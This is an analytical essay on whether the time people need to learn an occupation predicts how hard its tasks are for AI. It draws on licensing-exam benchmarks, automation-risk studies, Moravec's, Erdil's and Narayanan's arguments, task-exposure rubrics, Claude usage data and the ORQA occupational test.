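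The simplest protection against memorisation is to use questions written after the model's training ended. Hong and colleagues plan to replace their licensing questions every year with those from the latest exams, and found no matches between the current set and the web text. Jassem and colleagues recorded the date of every Polish exam so that researchers can compare a model's results on exams from before and after its release. Much lower scores on the newer exams would suggest that the model had memorised older questions.

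A very broad memory is an advantage even on fresh questions. Many medical questions are hard for people because they concern a rare disease or an unusual side effect, and a model that has read most of the published medical literature can recall both. This ability is useful to a doctor with a puzzling patient. But a person who knows about the rare disease has usually also seen hundreds of common cases, and using the exam score to judge skill relies on that link. Recall also explains much of the pattern in Korea, where models did well in medicine, which is similar everywhere, and badly in Korean law, which they had probably read much less about.

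The format of a test can raise or lower a score. Guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 58% on the Korean licensing questions when the instructions were in English and 29% on the same questions when they were in Korean. The model often ended its answer with "The best answer is" and did not name one. A human candidate who could do the work would not lose half their marks this way, so a low score may understate what a model can do.

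AI models did worse on questions with figures in some tests and better in others. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 each got four of the nine construction questions with figures right, compared with about 85% of the text questions, though nine questions are too few to measure the gap well. In the reactor study, the original Gemma 4 scored 71% on questions with figures and 47% on those without. After training, the best version scored 68% with figures and 83% without. The two kinds of question covered different topics, so the figures may not have caused the differences.

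An exam score also means something different for an AI because the model usually takes only part of the qualification. Besides the exam that Hwang and colleagues used, which has no questions on emergency procedures, a reactor operator must pass a written exam about a particular plant and an operating test. Polish vocational exams cover trades such as forestry and metalwork, but Jassem and colleagues deliberately drew no conclusions about practical skill, since testing it would need a robot. In these occupations, a model that passes the exam has passed only the part that is easiest to put on a screen.

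### What a score can still show

Exams are still useful for testing AI. A high score on questions the model has not seen shows that it has the knowledge needed to answer them. A low score is also informative if researchers have checked that the exam format did not cause it. For example, a model's score of 52% on reactor fundamentals was enough to show, without an operating test, that it was not ready for the control room.

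Exams also track progress, since every model can be given the same questions and marked the same way. On the Polish exams, Meta's largest Llama 2 model scored 46% in July 2023, and a Llama 3.1 model of the same size scored 67% a year later. Leaked questions in the training data could explain some of the rise, but the rise is too large and too consistent with other tests for them to explain most of it.

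Scores can rank models reliably even when the questions have faults. Hong and colleagues removed flawed and easy questions from the older Korean test, keeping 2,587 of about 35,000. Models scored lower on the cleaned version, but their order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.995), partly because the cleaned version is a subset of the original, with the same multiple-choice format and subjects. A ranking on exam questions also may not carry over to work. Two models that roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index were far apart on its staff's own tasks.

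An employer could reasonably use exam scores to decide which models to try, much as companies use degrees to screen job applicants. They would still need a trial to find out whether a model can do the job.

### A study that could settle the question

To find out whether a score means the same for both groups, researchers would need to give people and models the same exam and then the same work, including tasks that the exam does not cover. Let X be a candidate's exam score and W the quality of their work, marked by professionals who don't know who did it. Let M be 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The researchers could then estimate

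W = α + βX + γM + δXM

If γ and δ are both close to zero, a model does about as well at work as a person with the same exam score. If γ is −20 and δ is zero, the exam is still useful, but an employer should expect a model's work to be 20 points worse than that of a person with the same score. If δ is negative, each extra exam point predicts a smaller improvement in a model's work than in a person's.

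The human group should include trainees and people who failed the exam, because a study of only successful candidates would show little about how scores relate to work. The questions should be new, and some should require written answers so that researchers can measure the effect of format. Recording results for each question, as well as the total, would also show which questions break measurement invariance.

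The hardest part of such a study would be finding enough independent models. Models from a handful of companies learn from similar data and tend to get the same questions wrong, so testing twenty of them would provide less evidence than testing twenty independent candidates. The result might also not hold for the next generation of models, so researchers would have to repeat the study.

Accountancy would be a sensible place to start because it has licensing exams in many countries, plenty of trainees at different stages, and work done mostly on a computer. None of the four exam studies measured its models' job performance in this way, so there is still no figure for γ or δ in any occupation they covered.

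## Three views on whether long human training makes a task hard for AI

Few occupations have a direct test of how well AI does the work, so a rule for predicting how hard an untested task will be for AI would help. One obvious candidate is the time people need to learn the task, which O\*NET's Job Zones already grade. Researchers disagree about whether such a rule would work. Some older estimates suggest that work requiring long training is hard to automate. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the forecaster Ege Erdil give reasons to expect a weak or even reversed relation, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that any law relates the two.

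### Long training as a sign of complex judgement

Radiologists in the United States train for about 13 years after high school, and few people would accept this if a list of instructions could do the same job. The argument from training time is that some work, like radiology, needs judgement that people develop slowly, and that a machine will have trouble with that work for the same reason.

The best-known numbers supporting this view come from Frey and Osborne (2013). *The Future of Employment* estimated how likely it was that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 occupations by hand with a group of machine learning researchers, counting one as automatable only if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks. They then trained a classifier to predict the labels from nine O\*NET variables covering the abilities that engineers found hardest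 to build: handling objects in cluttered places, being creative and dealing with people.

Occupations with a probability above 0.7 made up 47% of US employment. Occupations with higher probabilities tended to have lower wages and a smaller share of graduates. The probability was 0.047 for mathematicians, 0.042 for developers of application software and 0.99 for tax preparers.

"The Future of Employment" did not include training time among its nine variables. Education appeared to protect jobs from automation because jobs that need creativity and persuasion mostly go to graduates. There were many exceptions, including accountants, whose estimated probability of automation was 0.94, and nuclear reactor operators (0.95). Barbers got 0.80 and hairdressers 0.11, a gap that is hard to explain by anything in the work. The classifier was quite accurate at reproducing hand labels left out of its training,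 but that only shows that its output matched the researchers' opinions in 2013.

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) had already offered an explanation of why some tasks are hard for machines that does not depend on training. It calls a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, as with record-keeping or repetitive assembly. Much of what people do is not routine because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell". Most adults can drive through city traffic or read messy handwriting on a cheque, but in 2003 nobody could write down the rules for doing so.

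"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" classes medical diagnosis, legal writing, janitorial work and truck driving as non-routine. The first two need long training and the other two need very little. In US data from 1960 to 1998, industries that adopted computers quickly moved away from routine tasks, as did workers at all levels of education. On this account, long training protected a job only if it taught something that nobody could turn into rules.

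Autor and colleagues were explicitly describing programs that people write by hand. A system that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state the rules, so the obstacle becomes a shortage of examples. Frey and Osborne made much the same point in 2013, arguing that enough data would let machines do almost anything outside their three problem areas.

Creative and social work turned out to be less safe from automation than Frey and Osborne had thought. A decade later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, they recalled that they had rated scientists, journalists and software engineers as low risk, and asked whether they had underestimated automation. They now saw physical presence as the main barrier to automation. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, remote jobs are more likely to be automated and in-person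 communication gains value. Frey and Osborne also suspected that language models were close to their upper limit, but later progress has proved them wrong.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This fits the early history of AI well. Moravec recalls in *The Universal Robot* that by 1965 programs were proving theorems in logic and geometry and solving calculus problems.

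His explanation was evolutionary. The parts of the brain that handle the senses and movement come from about a billion years of natural selection, so people are extremely good at sensing and moving and do both without noticing. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels difficult because people are still bad at it.

If this view is right, training time leaves out the hardest part of learning a job. A new hotel cleaner needs only a few days of training because they can already see, balance, grip a wet glass and recognise a dirty towel. A robot has to acquire these abilities too, but no occupational database counts the years of childhood in which people learn them, or the evolution that made that learning possible.

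### Erdil's account of the brain

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thought Moravec's explanation was incomplete. Basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do, so age alone can't make a skill hard to reproduce.

Erdil starts from how much the genome can encode. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. Even at two bits per base pair, or 750 megabytes, it is more than 100,000 times too small to specify the strength of every synapse. It can only set out the brain's general structure, a good way of learning and some basic instincts, so people must acquire the rest during their lives.

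If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, a person's learning over their first 30 years, about a billion seconds, takes roughly 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Leading AI systems already used more computation than this in 2024, and far more data. They were still worse than people at many things, so Erdil concluded that the brain has better algorithms for some tasks.

On one view, the tasks that are hard for AI should be those where natural selection favored skill strongly and for a long time. Vision and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it is little use to an animal whose companions are bad at it. Advanced reasoning is useful but too recent.

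Erdil also offers a way to spot such skills without knowing their history. Heavy selection leaves little variation between people, and people tend to call a skill easy when nearly everyone does it about equally well. So the larger the gap between an ordinary person and the best person after equal training, the earlier AI should take over the task.

The rule makes no direct prediction about training time, because it includes the condition "after equal training". Mathematicians and surgeons both train for many years, but Erdil expected the reasoning in mathematics to be automated early and surgery late. Any reversed relation arises because most occupations with long training are desk jobs.

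He expected AI to take on four kinds of work early: abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and parts of senior management. In management, he expected AI to make people more productive without replacing them. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate.

Two years later, his prediction about mathematics has held up best. Agents now complete long software projects too, but this was easier to foresee because AI coding assistants were already in wide use in 2024. Progress in art was also easier to foresee, since an AI imitation of Drake and The Weeknd had gone viral in 2023. Senior management is harder to judge because work samples leave out so much of the job. AI has not taken over the work of mechanics, plumbers or surgeons. Models' weak results on Epoch AI's own research tasks suggest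 that AI has progressed more slowly in science as a whole than in mathematics.

Schaal (2025) builds on the theory in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, which had three language models rate about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on variation between people, availability of data, unwritten knowledge and the brain's algorithmic advantage. Management, technical and scientific jobs had the highest exposure, and maintenance, farming and construction the lowest. The index is negatively related to Frey and Osborne's. It agrees closely with Erdil's list, but this is weak support because the models' instructions included examples, such as debugging software as a task with abundant data. The index also relies on ratings, not on tests of AI performing the tasks.

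### Narayanan's objection

Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that nobody had tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other, but the sample is hard to choose.

Thousands of tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and programmers handle them without publishing anything. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script, and researchers mostly leave them alone. The interesting tasks are easy only for people, such as playing football, or only for machines, such as searching the web.

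For example, suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each of the four groups, so that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. If researchers ignore 20 of the tasks that are easy for both and 20 of those that are hard for both, the two difficulties have a correlation of −0.67 across the remaining 60. The paradox would then appear strongly in the literature even though it was false.

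Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs Moravec admired worked in closed worlds with fixed rules, such as stacking blocks, and broke down outside them. Reasoning about law or medicine needs common sense, which the evolutionary explanation counts among the things that are hard for AI. There may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine can learn without the older abilities it depends on.

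Narayanan's best counterexample is computer vision, which people used to cite as a typical hard problem for AI until deep learning brought sudden progress around 2012. Most of the ideas behind deep learning existed before Moravec's book came out, and the missing part was the use of graphics processors. Narayanan thinks robotics could also advance suddenly, so he considers it a mistake to tell manual workers that they are safe.

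The sampling argument seriously weakens the slogan that hard things are easy and easy things are hard, but it does less damage to Erdil's prediction about the order in which AI will learn jobs that people already do. Tasks that nobody can do have no training time and do not appear in O\*NET. The Department of Labor chose O\*NET's tasks, so AI researchers' interests don't shape the list. The list is still biased, because tasks that were easy for both people and machines tend to disappear from jobs once machines do them.

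Vision is a mixed case for Erdil's account. Chess fell to AI first, as the account would suggest, and object recognition came much later. But the account gives an order and no dates, so no one could have used it in 2011 to predict that the breakthrough in vision was a year away. Similarly, a plumber's work could come late in the order and still be automated soon.

Narayanan called superhuman AI reasoning a myth, and the rapid progress models have since made on research mathematics counts against that claim. But mathematics has precise rules and others can check a proof, so it belongs with the closed domains where he expected AI to do well. Law would be a better test between his view and Erdil's. Legal argument is recent in evolutionary terms, lawyers differ greatly in ability and there is a huge amount of legal text, so by Erdil's criteria AI should become good at it early. Narayanan expects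 slow progress because a model can't write millions of legal arguments and get quick feedback on which ones were good.

His position is therefore less agnostic than it sounds, because he uses other predictors in place of human difficulty, chiefly whether a domain is closed and how quickly a system gets accurate feedback.

### One model trained once

There is a simpler reason, unrelated to evolution, why long human training might not make a task hard for AI. Every human specialist has to be trained separately. A new radiologist learns the same anatomy as the last one, and a new tax preparer learns the same deductions. A developer trains a general model once, adds some training for particular fields, and then copies it at almost no cost.

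Let *h* be the years a person needs for a field and *n* the number of specialists. Let *G* be the cost of training the general model and *s* the cost of the extra training for one field. Then, summing over fields,

Human training = Σ n × h

AI training = G + Σ s

Suppose that 1,000 radiologists train for 13 years each and 1,000 tax preparers train for six months each. Their training takes 13,500 years in total, of which 13,000 are for radiology. Training another 1,000 radiologists would take another 13,000 years. For the developer, the cost of adding radiology to a general model is only *s*. If the model has already learned medical vocabulary, anatomy and the style of a report, *s* might be no larger for radiology than for tax preparation. Radiology would then take a person 26 times as long to learn as tax preparation, but the cost of training the AI would be about the same for both.

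Much of *h* also reflects how slowly people take in information. Erdil points out that many language models can read 50,000 words in about ten seconds. At 250 words a minute, a person needs more than three hours. Years of professional study include a great deal of reading, which a model can do in very little time.

Shared training helps only if the general model has covered the field, which may be why leading models did worse on Korean law than on medicine. Low cost also does not guarantee good work.

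Human training would again be linked to difficulty for AI if *s* rose with *h*. This could happen in occupations where people train for years because experience is scarce, since it would be scarce for AI developers too.

Skills that people rarely write down are one example. An apprentice learns by listening to a plumber and watching the plumber's hands, and little of this ends up in the text that models learn from. Schaal's ratings suggest that better-paid work involves more of this unwritten knowledge, which gives the argument from training time some support in the case of senior professionals. Recordings of people at work could reduce this obstacle, but someone has to make them.

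Slow feedback has a similar effect. If it takes six months to find out whether a repair has held, a worker who needs ten rounds of trial and adjustment will take five years to learn. A model with records of 10,000 old repairs and their outcomes could skip most of this. Without records, or if it has to try methods that nobody has used before, the model needs the ten rounds too. Running many repairs at once makes each round more informative but no shorter.

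Physical practice is the most obvious obstacle, since a robot has to practice in real time. Here too, a developer can share what one robot learns with all the others, so the difficulty is in training the first one. But the need for physical practice also makes some jobs with very short human training hard for AI. It might explain why plumbing is harder than cleaning, but it gives no reason to expect cleaning to be easier than reading radiographs.

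### Four cases

The arguments lead to different predictions for four ordinary tasks. Erdil mentions plumbers himself, and the other entries apply the reasoning described above.

| Task | Typical human training | If training time tracks difficulty | On Erdil's account | On Narayanan's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a radiograph report | About 13 years | Hardest | Early | Depends on records and feedback |
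| Preparing a tax return | Weeks or months | Fairly easy | Early | Easy where the rules settle the answer |
| Repairing plumbing | Four or five years | Fairly hard | Late | Hard now, but could change suddenly |
| Cleaning a hotel room | Days | Easiest | Late | Hard now, but could change suddenly |

Erdil's view gives a less clear prediction for reading radiographs than the table suggests. The task uses vision, which is ancient, but other points favour early automation. Evolution never selected anyone for spotting a faint shadow on a lung, doctors differ in how well they do it, and hospitals store huge numbers of images with their reports. Narayanan would add that an error in a report can go unnoticed for months, and that the patient may have a condition that appears in few of the stored images.

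Nearly everyone agrees that preparing a tax return is largely automatable. Autor and colleagues would call most of it routine, and Frey and Osborne gave tax preparers one of their highest probabilities of automation. The hard part is helping a client who brings unsorted receipts and only half remembers the details of a second home.

The plumbing repair is fairly hard for AI on all three views, but for different reasons. Frey and Osborne's 0.35 reflects the difficulty of working in cramped spaces and handling awkward objects. A model may already be able to suggest why a boiler is losing pressure, but it can't reach behind the boiler to check.

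Even the sources behind the first argument disagree about cleaning hotel rooms. Autor and colleagues put cleaning among the non-routine manual tasks, where computers could do little. Frey and Osborne hand-labelled housekeeping cleaners as not automatable, but their classifier still gave them a 0.69 probability of being automatable, probably because the job scores low on creativity and persuasion. Frey and Osborne also point out that nobody automated lamplighting by building a robot to climb lampposts. Robots might likewise clean hotel rooms without matching a cleaner's skill if hotels redesigned the rooms for them.

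Comparing the tax return with the plumbing repair does little to settle the question, because AI should do the tax return first under both the argument from training time and Erdil's account. The two accounts differ on the radiograph and the hotel room. If AI writes reliable radiograph reports years before a robot can turn over a hotel room, the argument from training time will have been wrong about that pair, but a useful test needs many more pairs on which the accounts differ.

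## What the data show about training, education and AI performance

Nobody seems to have timed how long people need to learn several hundred tasks and then given AI the same tasks. Researchers instead estimate training from Job Zones, years of schooling or wages, and AI performance from predicted time savings, the outcomes of chatbot conversations, or answers to questions about an occupation's rules. Predicted time savings grow with training up to Job Zone 4, success in chatbot conversations falls slightly as requests need more schooling, and AI's scores on questions about occupational rules have almost no relation to wages.

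### Exposure by Job Zone

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known rubric for rating exposure to language models. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. In the middle version of the measure, a task counts as 1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, 0.5 if extra software would have to be built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is roughly the average over its tasks. For example, if an occupation has ten tasks, and a chatbot alone could halve the time for three of them and would need extra software for another four, the score is (3 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 = 0.5.

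No occupation in Job Zone 1 scored above 0.5, compared with about 6% in Zone 2, 11% in Zone 3, 35% in Zone 4 and 26% in Zone 5. Exposure thus rose with preparation up to Zone 4, the opposite of what one would expect if long training made work hard for AI. But the raters worked from one-sentence task descriptions and a general idea of what models can do, and they did not have to explain where the time would be saved.

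Rubrics of this type can produce odd ratings. One of O\*NET's tasks for restaurant hosts is to receive and record reservations. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, show that under one recent rubric, AI could save 80 to 100% of the time this task takes. They estimate 0 to 25%, because a chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's booking system can do little more than draft messages.

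Wan and colleagues reach their estimates by simulating an interview between a labour economist and a worker, with a language model playing the worker. The model invents a person with an employer, a job title and some years of experience. It describes the task in detail, breaks it into steps and estimates how many minutes each one takes. It then reads a prompt written for the task and a language model's answer to it, and goes through the steps again to estimate where a chatbot of that quality would help and how many minutes it would save. Another pass removes steps that belong to other tasks in the same job. The researchers run the interview three times and keep the median.

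The table shows the steps the model produced for one task of computer programmers, writing and revising programs with the help of workflow charts.

| Step | Minutes without AI | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the request with the product manager | 30 | 10 |
| Review the existing code and documentation | 45 | 10 |
| Design the workflow diagram | 60 | 25 |
| Define data formats and interfaces | 40 | 17 |
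| Outline the core algorithm | 45 | 25 |
| Split the work into subtasks and estimate the effort | 20 | 10 |
| Walk colleagues through the design | 25 | 8 |
| Revise and publish the design document | 25 | 10 |
| Total | 290 | 115 |

The saving is 115 / 290, or about 40%, before the last pass removes any steps. Wan and colleagues call a task moderately exposed if AI could save at least 25% of the time, and highly exposed if it could save at least 50%. In 46.6% of the 857 occupations they compared, at least half the tasks were moderately or highly exposed. Under the rubric, the share was 68.7%.

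The two methods give different estimates of how much exposure there is, but under both, exposure rises with training from the merged Job Zone 1-2 to Zone 4 and then levels off or falls at Zone 5.

One possible reason is that jobs requiring more preparation tend to involve more reading and writing, so a tool that handles text well will seem more useful in them. In the simulated estimates, occupations where writing and reading comprehension matter more have more moderately or highly exposed tasks, with a correlation of 0.75 for each skill, compared with only 0.29 for science. Zone 5 also includes surgeons and dentists, who do much of their work by hand, which probably lowers its average. Physical interaction was the most common reason for a low simulated estimate. Live conversation, privacy rules and company software that a chatbot cannot reach also led to many low estimates.

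The simulation's weak point is that the worker is imaginary and nobody timed the work. A real programmer might spend most of the 25 minutes saved on the algorithm checking it, much as checking slowed down the freelancers whom Wang and colleagues recorded. The estimates have some outside support, since 73% of the tasks that people noticeably use Claude for are ones where the simulation predicts a saving of at least 25%. The estimates also cover only chatbots, and agents that can log in to a booking system would change the restaurant host's figure.

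Wan and colleagues also tested ten models on work-related requests. A language model judged each answer against a reference model's answer, so the scores show which model does better on an activity but are a poor guide to which work is hard.

### Success in real conversations

For *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from a week in November 2025. For each one, Claude estimated how many years of schooling someone would need to understand the user's prompt, how long a person would have needed to do the task alone, and how long the person and Claude took together. Claude also judged whether the task had succeeded. Anthropic then matched the conversations to O\*NET tasks and averaged Claude's answers for each task.

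Tasks that need less than a high school education, such as answering basic questions about products, had a success rate of 70%, compared with 66% for college-level tasks, such as developing an analysis plan. But the speedup was greater for prompts that need more schooling, at 12 times for those that need 16 years and 9 times for those that need 12. An hour's work would take five minutes with the larger speedup and just under seven with the smaller one, so the difference in time saved is less than two minutes.

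Anthropic reports that complex tasks show a larger net gain even after adjusting for their lower success rate. In these data, AI fails slightly more often on tasks associated with more schooling, but the benefit is also slightly larger.

The schooling level here describes the text of the prompt, not any job. A twelve-year-old could follow a homeowner's question about why a circuit breaker trips whenever the dryer starts, but fixing the fault safely takes a trained electrician. A student who pastes in a page of Kant submits a college-level prompt that involves no occupational training. Anthropic raises a similar problem with another of its measures, which predicts the education each O\*NET task needs. That measure gives a low value to an electrician's task of connecting wires to circuit breakers, although other economists would call it expert work.

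Claude also judged both sides of the comparison. Anthropic checked Claude's verdicts on success against a human researcher's for a small set of conversations, and they matched more closely when Claude was asked a simple question than an elaborate one. But errors about tax law are harder to notice than errors about a household appliance. If Claude misses more of the errors in expert conversations, the real gap in success is wider than four points.

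Users bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, and they may stop bringing those it has done badly. Suppose Claude could do 80% of all simple tasks and only 40% of all complex ones. If people learned which complex tasks to do themselves, the success rates in the logs could still be close together. Users' choice of model also hides some of the difference. In Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026), a follow-up with data from February, paying users chose the company's most capable class of model more often for tasks from better-paid occupations.

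Success rates are lower in countries where prompts need more schooling but higher in US states where they do, although the link across states disappears when Anthropic controls for income and other features of use. A four-point difference is a poor basis for a general rule about human training when the relation depends this much on who is using the AI.

Other differences in the same data are much larger. Claude judged 78% of requests for help with everyday life successful, compared with 61% of requests for software development. The software prompts needed about 14 years of schooling and the everyday ones about 9, but the software prompts also asked for longer pieces of work, so schooling may not be why they were harder.

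Experience with AI matters about as much as schooling does. In the February data, people who had joined at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 points higher than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and 4 when it also controlled for model, country and type of use. Average schooling per prompt fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years between November and February, as more casual users arrived. A change in the success rate between the two reports could therefore come from changes in the users as easily as from changes in the model.

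The latest edition, Anthropic's June 2026 report, links survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their conversations with Claude. Respondents with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do entirely on its own about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents mostly mentioned judgement and knowledge of context, and the experienced ones were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people.

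This is the best support in these data for the view that slowly acquired skill is hard for AI, but it has two problems. The data are opinions, which experienced people may hold partly because they would like them to be true. Senior staff also do different work. A manager with 20 years' experience spends much of the day in meetings that new recruits don't attend, and AI may be bad at meetings for reasons that have little to do with how long managers take to learn their jobs.

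### Questions from official sources

An exam of occupational knowledge avoids the problem of self-selected tasks because every model gets the same questions. Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026), in *ORQA*, built one with an automated pipeline. For each occupation, they listed trusted websites, such as those of regulators, licensing boards and professional associations. Language models took short passages from these sites and turned each into a six-option multiple-choice question. One question for veterinarians is about the workplace air limit for certain anaesthetic gases, which a US safety agency sets at 2 parts per million over an hour.

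The test has 480 questions covering 116 occupations, drawn from 187 websites. Fifteen models answered each question three times without web access. Claude Opus 4.6 got 62.4% right, GPT-5.4 60.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.7%, while guessing would get about 17%. These were leading models when they came out, and newer ones would probably do better.

The leading models scored 78 to 80% on questions about healthcare practitioners, 44 to 46% on installation, maintenance and repair, and 36 to 43% on office and administrative support. Healthcare practitioners train for longer than most office workers, so if anything these results go against the argument from training time. GPT-5.4 got every question wrong for both actuaries, who usually spend years passing professional exams, and sheet metal workers, who often learn through an apprenticeship.

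These scores are less informative than they look because they come from only 52 questions on healthcare, 23 on office support and 13 on installation and repair. One more correct answer would raise the repair score by almost 8 points. The healthcare lead is probably real, but the order of office support and repair could easily be due to chance. The zeros are based on four questions for actuaries and three for sheet metal workers. A model that gets 60% of questions right has about a 6% chance of missing any given three (0.4³), so a few zeros would be expected by chance among the 106 occupations with at least three questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored zero on the same two occupations, but this adds little evidence because the leading models tend to miss the same questions.

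Krishnan and colleagues threw out any question that three smaller models all answered correctly. If most of an occupation's rules are common knowledge, this leaves only questions about the obscure ones, and the occupation looks harder for AI than it is. The remaining questions are often about facts that a worker would look up. One question for flight attendants, for example, is about boarding pay under a single airline's union contract. With a basic web search, the leading models' overall score rose to between 78 and 80%.

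A second version of the test takes its answers from popular replies in online forums, where workers ask each other about problems on the job. Some occupations' scores were very different on this version. Across the fifteen models, the average for nurse practitioners was 83% on the official questions and about 53% on the forum ones. For sheet metal workers, the leading models scored zero on the official questions, while all fifteen models averaged about 41% on the forum ones. Each of these figures comes from three or four questions, so they mostly show how unreliable a single occupation's score is.

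Krishnan and colleagues compared the models' accuracy with wages, a rough stand-in for training, across the whole sample. When they counted every occupation equally, the correlation was 0.22, meaning the models did slightly better on higher-paid work. When they weighted occupations by employment, the correlation was −0.02, which is essentially zero.

### Four kinds of work on three measures

The table compares four kinds of work on ORQA, the OECD's AI Capability Gap index and GDPval, in which professionals judge AI's work against a colleague's. For GDPval, it shows the broad bands in which Krishnan and colleagues place individual occupations. Some cells use one occupation to represent its group, and a dash marks a pair not included in the comparison.

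| Kind of work | OECD gap index (lower means AI is closer) | ORQA | GDPval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 5.8 | 42% for lawyers, average of 15 models | 50% or more for lawyers |
| Healthcare | Psychiatrists among the furthest from AI | 78–80%, leading models | Under 25% for nurse practitioners |
| Office support | 0.8 | 36–43%, leading models | – |
| Installation and repair | – | 44–46%, leading models | Excludes manual work |

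Office support is the work that AI comes closest to matching on the gap index, but it has the lowest ORQA scores of the three groups with figures for the leading models. Lawyers also rank above nurse practitioners on GDPval, where they are in the top and bottom bands respectively, but on ORQA the models scored 42% on lawyers' questions and 83% on nurse practitioners'.

Across the nine occupations that appear in both GDPval and ORQA, average ORQA accuracy is higher where GDPval win rates are lower. By Krishnan and colleagues' own figures, ORQA accuracy averages 46% in the three occupations with high GDPval win rates, 63% in the five with middling ones, and 83% in the only occupation with a low one. With so few questions per occupation, this pattern may be noise, but it certainly doesn't show the broad agreement they see between the two sets of results.

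Yet the two tests rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90 across the five models tested on both. Better models tend to do better on everything, so almost any reasonable test will put them in the right order. Ranking occupations is much harder because their positions depend on the questions in each test. A high correlation between two benchmarks across models is therefore no evidence that either benchmark can distinguish easy occupations from hard ones.

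### Why the measures disagree

The three results don't contradict each other, because the measures record different outcomes. Legal work is far from AI on the gap index because it demands high levels of language, reasoning and social skill. AI does well on the legal tasks in GDPval because those tasks require documents, which language models write fluently. ORQA tests whether a model can identify which rule applies, and a model that drafts an excellent brief may still get the rule wrong. A law firm might sensibly conclude that AI can draft for it, that someone must check every citation, and that clients will still want to meet a lawyer.

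Exposure measures time saved, not quality. Accountants could save hours on a report that AI gets wrong one time in three, provided they notice the errors. High exposure in an occupation that requires long training may even depend on that training, because it takes an expert to spot the errors quickly.

Another problem is that a Job Zone gives every task in an occupation the same number, even though the tasks can differ greatly in what they require. Anthropic gives the example of legal secretaries, who need about 12 years of education. One of their O\*NET tasks is searching databases for laws and court decisions relevant to a case. Anthropic's model predicts that this task needs 17.7 years, because it resembles the work of lawyers and paralegals. If AI does well on it, a study that groups tasks by Job Zone counts that as success on work that needs modest preparation.

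The time each task takes can also change the result. Anthropic calculates the share of a working day that Claude could complete successfully, which is

Effective coverage = Σ (share of working time × success rate)

over the tasks in the job. Claude covers only two of the nine tasks of data entry keyers, but one of those is reading and entering data from documents, which fills most of their day. Their effective coverage is therefore among the highest of any occupation. Radiologists also rank higher than a simple count of tasks would suggest, because Claude has high success rates on their two most time-consuming ones, interpreting images and writing reports. Microbiologists move down, since Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes up most of their time. Radiologists train for about 13 years and data entry keyers for a few months at most.

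### The effect of dropping physical tasks

Tests for language models have to leave out manual tasks. ORQA includes safety questions for sheet metal workers but doesn't test the metalwork itself. A survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which workers grade AI's output, is also limited to tasks that can be done in text. Leaving out manual tasks can create a relationship between training and difficulty that does not exist in the work as a whole.

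The following numbers are invented for illustration. They assume that in each job, AI succeeds at some share of the on-screen tasks and none of the physical ones. The last column is the share of the job done on a screen multiplied by AI's success rate on that work.

| Job | Human training | Share of work on a screen | Success on screen tasks | Success on the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing clerk | Weeks | 90% | 80% | 72% |
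| Hotel cleaner | Days | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Accountant | About 4 years | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Surgeon | More than 10 years | 30% | 60% | 18% |

A researcher who tests only the screen tasks finds 80% success in the two jobs with short training and 60% in the two with long training, and concludes that long training makes work harder for AI. When all the tasks in each job are counted, the averages are 38% and 37.5%, so the length of training makes almost no difference. The cleaner's 80% covers only 5% of the job, tasks such as reading a room list.

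AI scored an average of 47.6% on ORQA's questions about hands-on occupations, such as electrician and butcher, and 48.1% on those about desk occupations. These scores are plausible as a measure of written knowledge. If they measured how much of the work AI can do, a chatbot would be about as close to replacing a butcher as to replacing a data analyst.

Counting every physical task as a failure is also too simple, because it treats tasks no robot has tried the same as tasks robots have tried and failed. But for a study of what AI can do today, it is less misleading than leaving physical tasks out.

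### A dataset that would settle the question

The missing dataset would list tasks instead of occupations and record four things about each. These are its human training time, starting from a secondary education (T), its task duration (D), whether it is physical (P, which is 1 or 0), and whether AI's attempt met the standard. Professionals who don't know who did the work would judge the attempts. If p is AI's chance of success, researchers could then estimate

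log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log T + γ log D + δP

If β is clearly negative, tasks that take people longer to learn are harder for AI, even when they take equally long to carry out and are equally physical. If β is close to zero, training time doesn't help predict AI performance once a task's length and physical demands are known. A positive β would mean that AI does better on tasks that take people longer to learn.

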